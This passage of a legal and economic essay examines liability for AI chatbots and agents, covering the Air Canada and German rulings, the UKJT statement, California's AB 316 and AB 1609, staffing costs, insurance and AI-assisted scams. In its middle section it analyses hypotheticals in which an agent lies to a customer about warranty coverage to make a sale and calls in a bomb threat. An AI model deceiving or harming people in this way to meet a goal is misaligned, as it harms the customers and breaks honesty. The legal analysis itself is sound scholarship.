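The finding on reasonable care has little detail behind it. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not discuss what careful testing would have involved. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be imposing strict liability (liability without fault) for what chatbots say on companies' own websites. That fairly describes the result, but the tribunal applied a negligence test, so a company with good testing records could still try to show that it had taken care.

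Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 on the tribunal's own figures, because two of its additions are each off by $10 in the airline's favour.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions from Moffatt, who had no lawyer, and from an Air Canada employee. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced the relevant ones, so the case does not settle whether a company can use its terms to exclude liability for a chatbot's mistakes. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have been following a script. If so, the case is a weaker guide to software that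 generates statements nobody wrote.

### Google's summaries and a clinic's chatbot

A German ruling from 2026 deals directly with invented statements. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search displayed an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from search results. The summary answered yes, said the company was known for dubious business practices, and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The AI had confused both the publisher and a related company with unconnected businesses.

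On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I granted the two companies an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation (LG München I, 2026).

German courts normally treat a search engine as indirectly involved in harm caused by the pages it links to, so it becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule should also apply to AI Overviews, but a German court held it directly liable. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the ruling as treating the summary as something Google wrote rather than retrieved.

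The court had several reasons. The wording and order of the summary were new, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google controlled the algorithms and could have compared the summary with its sources. People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries. The court also noted that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy, because the websites the AI drew on had never made the false claims. That reasoning would apply to many other statements a language model invents.

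Google also argued that users know they must check what an AI writes. The court compared users of AI Overviews to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The ruling is narrower than some reports suggest. This kind of injunction does not require fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, and it awarded no damages. It also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's form. Foo (2026) reported on 12 June in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google planned to appeal and regarded the case as being about "specific and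 narrow errors". There appears to have been no appeal decision by early December.

Google built the AI it used, but many businesses buy theirs. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm considered that situation on 12 May 2026, in a case against Aesthetify, a German cosmetic-treatment company. Its chatbot told users that the two doctors who run the company, known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither had.

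Aesthetify replied that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate text from the company's website, and that nobody controlled its individual answers. The court still treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct, because Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and could influence what it produced. The company had shown that influence after the complaint by having the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which stopped the false answers. The court did not decide whether the result would be different if a user had provoked the false answer with leading questions.

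CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm ruling as not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno adds rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees the German courts converging. The rulings do reach similar conclusions, but under different statutes, and the Federal Court of Justice has not yet decided any of these cases.

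### The UK statement

English courts have said very little about false statements by chatbots. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests such claims may be impractical to litigate. Moffatt's claim was for $880, and few people would pay a lawyer to recover that.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) tried to clarify the law with its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) lists the barristers who wrote the statement. The 130-page document covers non-deliberate harm, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, so scammers are not its main concern.

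The UKJT statement's main conclusion is that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI and that England does not need a special liability regime (summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement isn't binding, but it may still be influential because English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

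Vicarious liability is the existing rule that fits AI worst. It makes one person legally responsible for a wrong done by another, typically an employer for an employee. The employer is liable even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. But the rule applies only when someone has committed a legal wrong, and software can't do that because it isn't a legal person. The UKJT therefore concludes that nobody is vicariously liable for what an AI does, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

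Customers could be worse off when software replaces staff. Suppose a bank employee carelessly gives a customer the wrong deadline. If the employee owed the customer a duty of care, the bank pays, even if it trained the employee well. If a chatbot makes the same mistake, the customer has to show that the bank itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the chatbot, so a bank that did all three well might owe nothing.

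A few legal duties, such as a school's duty to pupils during lessons, are non-delegable, which means an organisation remains responsible for careful performance even if it gives the work to someone else. These duties could close part of the gap, but Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* describes them as rare, and an ordinary customer-service enquiry probably wouldn't involve one.

English law calls much the same wrong as in Moffatt's case negligent misstatement. The UKJT first asks whose statement it was. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a company may be liable if the chatbot made the statement on its behalf or if the company adopted it. A chatbot on a company's own website would normally meet that test. The customer must then prove a duty of care, carelessness, reliance and loss.

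Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports the UKJT's view that companies which develop or deploy AI are likely to be liable for harm it causes autonomously, unless harmful acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a language model giving a false answer.

However, a chatbot's reputation for making things up can count against the customer too. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* reports that the UKJT's January draft listed this reputation among the relevant facts, along with whether users could tell they were talking to a machine. Knowing that a chatbot invents answers gives the company more reason to check them and the customer less reason to rely on them. The Canadian and German rulings favoured the customer on this point. The Hamm court was the most direct, reasoning that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot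 if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

The UKJT treats deceit much more narrowly. Deceit is the civil wrong of making a false statement knowingly or recklessly, intending someone to rely on it. On the taskforce's analysis, a developer or user is liable for an AI's deceit only if they intended it to produce the statement and intended someone to believe it. This covers a scammer who sets up a chatbot to lie, but probably not a business whose chatbot starts lying without being told to.

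### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, limits the defenses available in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

No defendant was known to have succeeded with that argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee gave Air Canada as an example of a defendant that had tried it. The law was therefore a precaution in case courts later accepted the argument.

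The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would read it too broadly and bar defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI had behaved, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

A defendant can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. In practice this may sound a lot like the forbidden defence, "the AI did it, so we aren't responsible". But a company that says "we tested it thoroughly and had no reason to expect this" is at least making an argument about its own conduct, which a court can examine.

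Jones Walker emphasises that AB 316 does not make companies strictly liable. The person suing must still prove every element of the claim, including a lack of reasonable care in a negligence case. A fraud case requires proof of knowledge or intent, which AB 316 does not establish.

### When an agent deceives and nobody told it to

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to sell extended warranties. The agent has the correct terms of the manufacturer's free warranty, which covers the battery, but it tells a customer that the battery is not covered. The customer pays $200 for protection they already had. Nobody at the retailer suggested the lie or knew about it.

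*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) repeats a more extreme hypothetical from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which an agent asked how to avoid a boring lecture calls in a bomb threat. In both examples, the user wanted something innocent and the agent chose a dishonest way to get it.

A human salesperson who knowingly told the customer the same falsehood would commit deceit, and the retailer would normally be vicariously liable. When software makes the statement, it's unclear whose knowledge counts. The House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that fraud requires someone who knows a statement is false, does not believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true, so carelessness alone is not enough. The agent may have no beliefs in the legal sense, and the retailer didn't know about the statement.

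A court could look for knowledge or recklessness at the retailer. If managers had read transcripts in which the agent lied about batteries and left it running because sales were good, the fraud case against the retailer would be strong. The retailer would also have difficulty keeping the money once its managers knew. Under the doctrine of ratification, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* discusses, a company that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it.

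This approach gives the first customers little protection, because the retailer knows nothing until somebody complains or checks. It also gives the retailer a reason not to check. Knowing that the agent sometimes makes mistakes would probably not be enough, since every employer knows that about its staff.

A customer might also fail to prove fraud by combining the retailer's knowledge with the automated agent's words. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), a seller knew that a bungalow had defects, but the estate agent who made the misleading statement to the buyers did not. The English Court of Appeal refused to combine the seller's knowledge with the estate agent's words to make a fraud. A retailer that knows its warranty terms but not what its software is telling customers would have a similar defence.

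In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin warn that a company might escape liability simply by using an AI agent, because many areas of law make liability depend on intention and today's agents don't have intentions in the way people do. They would rely on objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person and don't require proof of a state of mind. The person or company that the AI acts for would be responsible.

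Under an objective standard, the retailer is liable if a reasonable retailer would have prevented the lie. For example, it could have tested the agent with questions about batteries, compared its answers with the warranty terms, or avoided rewarding it for sales alone. Under strict liability, the customer only has to prove that the statement was false and that relying on it cost them money.

A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the agent has 10,000 conversations a month and makes a false statement in ten of them, costing the customer $200 each time. An automated check that costs $500 a month would catch eight of the ten false statements.

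| Rule | Compensation without the check | Compensation with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or recklessness | Nothing until the retailer learns of the lies | Nothing for the two lies the check misses |
| Objective standard | $1,600, for the eight lies the check would have caught | Nothing for the two lies the check misses |
| Strict liability | $2,000, for all ten | $400, for the two lies the check misses |

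The check is worthwhile for the retailer under both the objective standard and strict liability, because it costs $500 and saves $1,600 in compensation. Under the objective standard, the two customers deceived by the remaining lies lose $200 each, although nobody was careless, whereas under strict liability the retailer compensates them, as it would if a human salesperson had lied.

The table assumes that customers can prove their claims, which is harder under an objective standard. A customer would have to show what a reasonable check would have been and that it would have caught the false statement, and the retailer holds most of the evidence. Nobody would hire an expert witness for a $200 claim. Under strict liability, the customer mainly needs a record of the conversation, such as the screenshot Moffatt had.

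The main argument against strict liability is that it makes companies pay for errors they couldn't reasonably have prevented, which may lead them to withdraw useful services. This argument is weaker when the company chose the software and earns money from its answers, and stronger when the customer provoked the false answer, the question Hamm left open.

Neither approach requires a finding that the retailer committed fraud. Such a finding usually has harsher consequences than one of negligence. In England, for example, a defendant liable for fraud may have to pay for losses that nobody could have foreseen. It seems sensible to compensate customers regardless of intent, and to reserve fraud, including criminal prosecution, for people who knew about the lie or did not care. The drawback is that an honest retailer would sometimes pay less for an automated agent's lie than for a human employee's.

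### Treating AI as the deployer's agent

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) proposes a simpler rule that treats an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. A company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries written by people it hired, and would be bound by contracts its representative signed in its name. Schneier argues that using AI for the same work should not change the result.

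Schneier also argues that if companies could blame faulty AI, they would have an incentive to replace people with it even where it was worse, because it would be cheaper and free them from liability for mistakes. They could also honour a chatbot's promises when that suited them and disown the rest.

The argument is persuasive for ordinary errors and promises, and the rulings against Air Canada and Aesthetify are consistent with it. But those rulings treated the chatbot as part of a website or as a technical tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) describes common-law agency as a consensual relationship between one person and another who acts for them. Software isn't a person and can't consent. Schneier's rule could survive this objection as an analogy that produces the same legal result as agency without classifying the software as an agent.

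The analogy between software and employees is least helpful in cases of deception. An employer answers for a salesperson's fraud because the salesperson had a dishonest state of mind. Even if the law treats software like an employee, there is no fraud for the employer to answer for if the software has no such state of mind. This difficulty doesn't arise in Schneier's examples, because inaccurate summaries and signed contracts can create liability without dishonesty.

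A court could fill the gap by asking whether a human employee with the same information would have been lying. The warranty agent had the correct terms, so a human in its place would have been, and the retailer would be as liable as if a person had made the statement. This would stop companies from reducing their liability by replacing staff with software. The weakness is that a language model can have the correct information and still give a false answer by mistake, as a careless employee might, and a transcript may not show whether the answer was a mistake.

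It can also be unclear whose agent the software is. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* asks whether an AI that acts for someone is an extension of that person's will, represents the company that made it, or acts on its own behalf. This is easier to settle for a chatbot on an airline's website than for a personal shopping assistant, which takes instructions from the user but is run by another company. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that such an assistant could be loyal to the company or platform that deploys it rather than to the user. If it lied to a seller to get a discount, both the user and that company could plausibly be responsible.

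American courts have begun to consider how responsibility might be shared. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which supplied employers with AI tools for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That theory treated Workday itself, not its software, as the agent, and the court had not decided whether Workday was liable. But the case shows that a business that supplies an AI may still be liable when the AI's conduct is attributed to the business using it.

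Another objection is that the rule could be too expensive for very large services. Schneier accepts that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands, and calculates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That figure multiplies a 10% error rate by all of Google's searches, so it is too high unless every search produces a summary. Most errors harm nobody, as Schneier acknowledges, but even a small share of so many could lead to many claims. Schneier would accept this if it forced Google to make serious errors extremely rare.

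Agency law would also protect businesses in some cases, because an employee's unauthorised promise normally binds a company only if the customer reasonably believed that the employee had authority to make it. Moffatt could reasonably believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's refund rules, but someone who spends an hour manipulating a chatbot into offering a car for a dollar could not reasonably believe that the offer was authorised.

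## How accountability restrains businesses from replacing staff with AI

Liability for a chatbot's mistakes doesn't by itself give a business a reason to keep its staff. A model costs much less than a person, so a company can pay for some errors and still save money.

### The staffing calculation

Replacing a person with a model saves money if:

cost of the person > cost of the model + expected liability + checking, compliance and insurance

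Each amount is an average per call. Expected liability is the chance of being held responsible for an error multiplied by the resulting cost.

Suppose a customer-service call costs $5 with a person and $0.50 with a model, but the model occasionally makes an error that costs the company $650, roughly what Air Canada had to refund for its chatbot's wrong answer. If this happens in one call in 200, the expected liability is $3.25 per call, which cuts the saving from $4.50 to $1.25. At one in 100, the expected liability is $6.50, and the model costs the company an average of $2 more per call than a person. The company breaks even at about one error in 144 calls.

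These figures assume that every error leads to a payment, but some customers never discover the error, and others don't think a claim is worth the trouble. The table shows the effect if only one error in ten costs the company anything.

| Calls with a $650 error | Saving per call if the company pays for every error | Saving per call if it pays for one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.50 | $4.50 |
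| 1 in 1,000 | $3.85 | $4.44 |
| 1 in 200 | $1.25 | $4.18 |
| 1 in 100 | −$2.00 | $3.85 |
| 1 in 20 | −$28.00 | $1.25 |

In the last column, the model could make a $650 error in almost 7% of calls before it cost more than the person.

Employers also pay for their staff's mistakes. If staff made the same error in one call in 400, the expected liability would be $1.63 per call, and replacing them with a model that errs in one call in 200 would save $2.88 per call instead of $1.25. A model that makes fewer mistakes than the staff reduces the company's liability. In England, a model with the same error rate might also reduce it, because vicarious liability probably doesn't extend to software.

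A company worried about liability can also check the model's answers. Suppose an automated check costs $0.30 per call and catches 80% of the costly errors. With one error in 200 calls, the company saves $3.55 per call instead of $1.25. With one in 100, it saves $2.90 instead of losing money. The company could also let the model answer questions about opening hours and send questions about refunds to people. Liability may therefore have more effect on how a business automates than on whether it does.

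The effect of liability also depends on how much a business saves in wages. The CFPB, the American consumer-finance regulator, cited a saving of about $0.70 per interaction in its 2023 report on bank chatbots. That figure comes from a 2017 forecast, so it is a poor guide to current models, but at that rate one $650 error in about 930 interactions would cancel the saving.

### Consumer-finance law and its enforcement

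Inaccurate answers are especially risky for banks. In a notice accompanying its report, the CFPB said it had repeatedly found that giving customers inaccurate information can be an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice, which federal law prohibits. Some of those findings concerned human customer-service staff, so the rule makes a chatbot more expensive than a person only if the chatbot makes more mistakes.

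According to an endnote, the 2023 report imposes no obligations and does not interpret any regulation or statute. Legal obligations come from the underlying laws, which still apply, but the CFPB now does much less to enforce them. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, records that the bureau revoked nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025 and dismissed most of its enforcement actions.

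The chatbot report is on neither the active nor the withdrawn list, perhaps because it was never formal guidance. But the bureau did withdraw a 2022 circular on data security, which the chatbot report cites for banks' duty to protect personal information. It also withdrew its guidance on states' power to enforce the same law, but states still have that power because it comes from the statute.

The public will also see less of what goes wrong, because the CFPB will stop publishing the narratives in consumer complaints. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* that the bureau considered them one-sided. The chatbot report had relied on these narratives. In one, a customer with a credit card payment due that day said a virtual assistant kept sending them in circles and that they expected to be charged a late fee.

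A bank loses nothing directly from that failure, and may even collect the fee. The CFPB suggested that some companies might choose automation partly because software may be less likely than a person to waive a fee or negotiate. Liability can discourage that choice only if it cancels out the financial gain, which is harder when the regulator brings few cases.

Banks widely used chatbots even when enforcement was stronger. By 2023, all ten of the largest American commercial banks used them, and about 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. Much of the industry relied on simple bots that chose from preset answers, which limited what they could get wrong. Liability may have made banks cautious, but language models had also only just become good enough to be an alternative to these simple bots.

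### Consent for AI-voiced calls

American telephone law treats software more strictly than people, unlike the rules on inaccurate information. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024) explains that a business therefore needs a person's prior express consent before calling them with an AI voice, except in emergencies and some other exempt cases. This restriction doesn't apply when an employee speaks on the same call instead, or when an AI answers a customer's call.

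The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets recipients claim $500 for each unlawful call, and up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. A company that used an AI voice to call 10,000 people without consent would save $45,000, at $4.50 per call, but risk at least $5 million in claims.

The FCC's ruling has had less legal force since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin* that an agency's interpretation of a statute does not bind federal district courts. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that businesses still need consent, because the Act itself restricts any "artificial or prerecorded" voice and an AI-generated voice is plainly artificial. This argument seems right for a fully synthetic voice.

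The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that text messages aren't "telephone calls" for private claims under the do-not-call rules. According to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*, each court may now decide for itself questions that FCC rulings used to settle. A national business would then have to follow the strictest court or run different systems in different places.

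### Disclosure and the right to reach a person

In 2018, California banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase. The state's new law on customer-service chatbots, AB 1609, covers honest businesses more directly. From 1 January 2027, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The EU's AI Act requires similar disclosure.

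A disclosure costs almost nothing to display, but it may lead more customers to ask for a person. AB 1609 also gives them a right to speak to one. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a company must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or to give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep the total wait under an hour.

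When a caller ends up with a person, the company pays for both the model and the person. In the earlier example, if 30% of callers do, the average call costs $2 and the saving before liability falls from $4.50 to $3. At 60% the saving is $1.50, and at 90% it disappears. In Riverside, California, 93% of callers to the city's information line choose a person over its $50,000 AI service, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). If a human call costs $5, the AI would have to take 10,000 calls to recover the $50,000. With only 7% of callers using it, the line would need about 143,000 calls to reach that number.

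AB 1609 is fairly mild, however. Companies can offer appointments, so they don't need staff waiting for every request. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One version, analysed by the California Assembly, would have started the 15-minute limit when a customer phoned and reached a chatbot, rather than when they asked for a person. Another allowed only five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute limit too rigid, but accepted that reaching a human agent can be hard.

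Software suppliers have begun to absorb some of the cost of transferring customers from AI to staff. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building these transfers into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. Businesses that use Zendesk still have to pay the person who finishes the conversation, but they no longer pay for the AI as well.

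California had already passed a narrower law for food-delivery platforms in October 2025. The platforms can use automated systems for complaints but must promptly connect customers to a person when automation can't solve the problem, Customer Experience Dive reports.

Rules about human staff can instead give businesses more reason to replace them with AI. In March 2026 the FCC asked for comments on limiting the share of calls that go to overseas call centres and letting customers transfer to an American representative. The proposal is aimed at foreign call centres rather than AI, but if it raised the cost of a human-handled call from $5 to $8, a business using a model that costs $0.50 per call would save $7.50 per call instead of $4.50.

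### Insurance

Some insurers have excluded AI-related claims from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover professional errors and claims against directors.

Excluding AI from general liability insurance would make little difference in a case like Air Canada's, because these policies mainly cover injury, property damage and a few other wrongs. A customer's purely financial loss usually falls under professional liability insurance, and the $650 in that case would be below most deductibles anyway.

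Defamation is a bigger concern, because general liability policies often cover it and the sums can be large. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge allowed Robby Starbuck's suit against Google to proceed. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. The judge has not decided whether Google is liable. Claims Journal also reported that month that insurers were increasingly interested in AI exclusions.

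Losing insurance matters most to small companies. Suppose each AI call carries a one-in-10-million chance of a $1 million claim, which adds only $0.10 to the average cost of a call. A company that takes 100,000 calls a year has a 1% chance each year of a claim that could put it out of business. It might pay $15,000 a year for insurance, but if no insurer will sell it a policy, the owner could reasonably decide to keep the staff. A company with 100 million calls a year would expect about ten such claims annually and could budget for them.

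Businesses whose insurance excludes losses from AI errors can sometimes buy separate cover. In 2025 Armilla began offering insurance for these losses, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Businesses that buy it can treat the premium as a cost of using the model. If an insurer charged more for higher error rates, businesses would also have a reason to test their chatbots.

### Whether liability keeps people in their jobs

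There is little public evidence that companies keep staff because of liability. Companies that reverse plans to replace staff tend to give other reasons. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had moved much of its customer service to AI, began recruiting people for that work again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts linked to a new voice bot after concluding that the jobs weren't redundant. Companies may prefer to talk about quality rather than lawsuits, so these statements don't rule out liability as another reason.

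Customers' dislike of AI customer service is much easier to document. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,001 American adults, which found that more than half had tried to get around a chatbot.

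Most of this dislike seems to be about poor service. In the poll Tangermann describes, 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents, commissioned the poll and benefits from that answer. But the most common complaint was that the bot didn't understand the caller, a problem that better models can fix.

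Losing customers can cost a company as much as liability does. If one caller in 1,000 left because of the chatbot, and each would have brought in $500 of future profit, the average loss would be $0.50 per call. If one in 100 left, it would be $5, more than the chatbot saves per call. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether a company kept its staff because it feared losing customers or because it feared lawsuits.

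Customers' dislike restrains a company only if they can leave. The CFPB points out that people have little or no choice of mortgage servicer or credit reporting company, and that in other markets they often discover how bad the service is only after signing up. Legal responsibility may matter more in those markets because companies face fewer other restraints.

Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that companies almost always use AI for work they don't care about doing well. This is too sweeping, since many companies use AI to write software their business depends on. But it plausibly describes some customer service, and it suggests that poor quality alone won't stop a company from replacing staff with AI.

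Liability has not stopped companies from replacing staff with AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in December 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month. The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or too low, because companies can also replace people by not filling vacancies. It also doesn't measure how many more people would have lost their jobs without liability.

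Awards to customers have been too small to stop many companies from replacing staff with AI. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars. A company saving US$4.50 per call would recover even 812 US dollars in about 180 calls.

The Air Canada award also shows why compensation can be a weak deterrent. The refund mostly returned money that the airline had gained from its chatbot's mistake. If a company refunds such money only to customers who complain, the mistake can be profitable overall. The $650 error in the staffing calculation is different because the company pays out money it would otherwise have kept.

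A small number of awards doesn't prove that liability has little effect. Few cases would reach a court if companies responded to liability by testing their chatbots well and settling complaints quickly, or if most customers gave up. Legal costs and losses from bad publicity can also be many times larger than an award.

AB 1609 could provide better evidence because it covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below that line before and after January 2027. If those above it kept more customer-service staff, the law would probably be the reason. The comparison would, however, measure the effect of a right to reach a person, not of liability for false answers.

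### A protection or a brake

Supporters of this restraint think customers need it. Schneier, for example, argues that companies shouldn't be able to escape liability by replacing people with AI. The labour unions that backed AB 1609 argued that chatbots get stuck in loops and waste hours of people's time. The Communications Workers of America, which sponsored the bill, also has members whose jobs are at stake, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

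The staffing calculation supports this view when liability matches the harm. If the AI makes one $650 error in every 100 calls, replacing a person saves the company $4.50 per call but costs customers an average of $6.50. A company liable for that $6.50 keeps the person. The bigger danger may be that liability restrains companies too little. If the AI makes one error in every 20 calls but the company pays for only one error in ten, the company still saves $1.25 per call, while customers bear an average of $29.25 in uncompensated losses.

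Opponents worry about rules that cost money even when a chatbot harms no one. InternetWorks, an industry group, objected that AB 1609 would treat a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike. The final law's definition of "services" excludes those that are free or have a free option, which answers part of this objection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that chatbots can be useful and efficient. A customer with a simple question may be better off asking a chatbot at night than waiting for an office to open.

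Liability can also help automation by giving customers a reason to trust it. Visa and OpenAI are developing AI agents to make purchases for people, and Schneier asks why anyone would trust one if Visa won't take responsibility when the agent buys something the customer didn't want. Schneier also accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. Both effects are likely, because a company that can afford to guarantee its agent's purchases will attract customers, while one whose agent makes too many mistakes will have to withdraw it.

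Liability will restrain businesses less as models improve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, exaggerated when he told an American banking regulator in 2025 that AI customer support "does not make mistakes", but if it made one $650 error in 10,000 calls, expected liability would be less than seven cents per call. The cost of complying with AB 1609 won't fall in the same way, because customers can ask for a person however accurate the chatbot is.

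## Why the same rules do not restrain scammers, and what does

Scammers are fully liable for their chatbots' output. A scammer who uses a model to tell someone that a fake investment is safe commits deceit, and the victim can sue for the lost money. It is also a crime. In the United States, wire fraud, which covers most schemes that use phones or the internet, carries up to 20 years in prison.

Using a model is no defence for a scammer, because the scammer intends the fraud. This makes scams simpler to judge than the case of a retailer whose automated warranty agent lies unprompted. Even if a scammer's model produces a new lie, the scammer set up the scheme that the lie serves, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone approved that particular lie.

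In practice, though, scammers rarely have to answer for what they do, and most of a model's mistakes cost them very little.

### What a mistake costs a scammer

In the staffing calculation, the business's error was a false answer that cost it $650. A scammer gives false answers on purpose, so the scammer's error is a reply that makes the target suspicious, and it costs the scammer whatever that target would have paid.

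Early in a scam, a scammer loses almost nothing when a model's mistake drives away a target. In the earlier example of a plausible letter, about 50 of the 20,000 people who reply are worth $2,000 each, so losing a random one costs the scammer about $5 on average. Suppose a business and a scammer both pay $5 per conversation for a person and $0.50 for a model, and the model blunders in one conversation in 20. If the business pays about $650 for each error, using the model costs it an extra $28 per conversation, while the scammer, who loses about $5 per error, saves $4.25.

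A scam chatbot can make some mistakes without losing the target. In a week-long chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the model forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but participants readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today."

Mistakes cost a scammer more when the victim is close to paying. Suppose someone who has chatted for weeks has an even chance of investing $50,000, which is less than half the average loss in the FBI's investment fraud complaints. A blunder that scares them off costs the scammer $25,000 on average, nearly 40 times the business's $650. If one conversation in 20 includes such a blunder, the average cost is $1,250 per conversation, enough to pay for many hours of a skilled person's work. Bosses who keep senior staff for the final stage are weighing the cost of mistakes against the cost of staff, much as a cautious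 bank does.

None of these figures includes compensation. A victim who knows only a false name and a Telegram account has nobody to sue, and a court order against someone in another country may be impossible to enforce. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) summarises a survey of 58,329 people in which only 4% of victims worldwide recovered their losses. Much of the recovered money probably came from banks rather than scammers.

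### Where the 0.05% figure comes from

Scammers can still go to prison, so the chance of punishment matters. Gressel and colleagues write that "fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught". They cite a Global Anti-Scam Alliance post, but its text doesn't contain the figure.

The number comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way. It combined several sets of official statistics to estimate how often cybercrime in the United States leads to an arrest.

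| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| State and local arrests for hacking, 2016 | 581 |
| Secret Service arrests for cybercrime, 2016 | 251 |
| FBI arrests for computer intrusion, assumed to match 2014 or 2015 | 49 to 105 |
| Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 2016 | 298,728 |
| Arrests divided by complaints | About 0.3% |
| The same, if only one victim in six reports the crime | About 0.05% |

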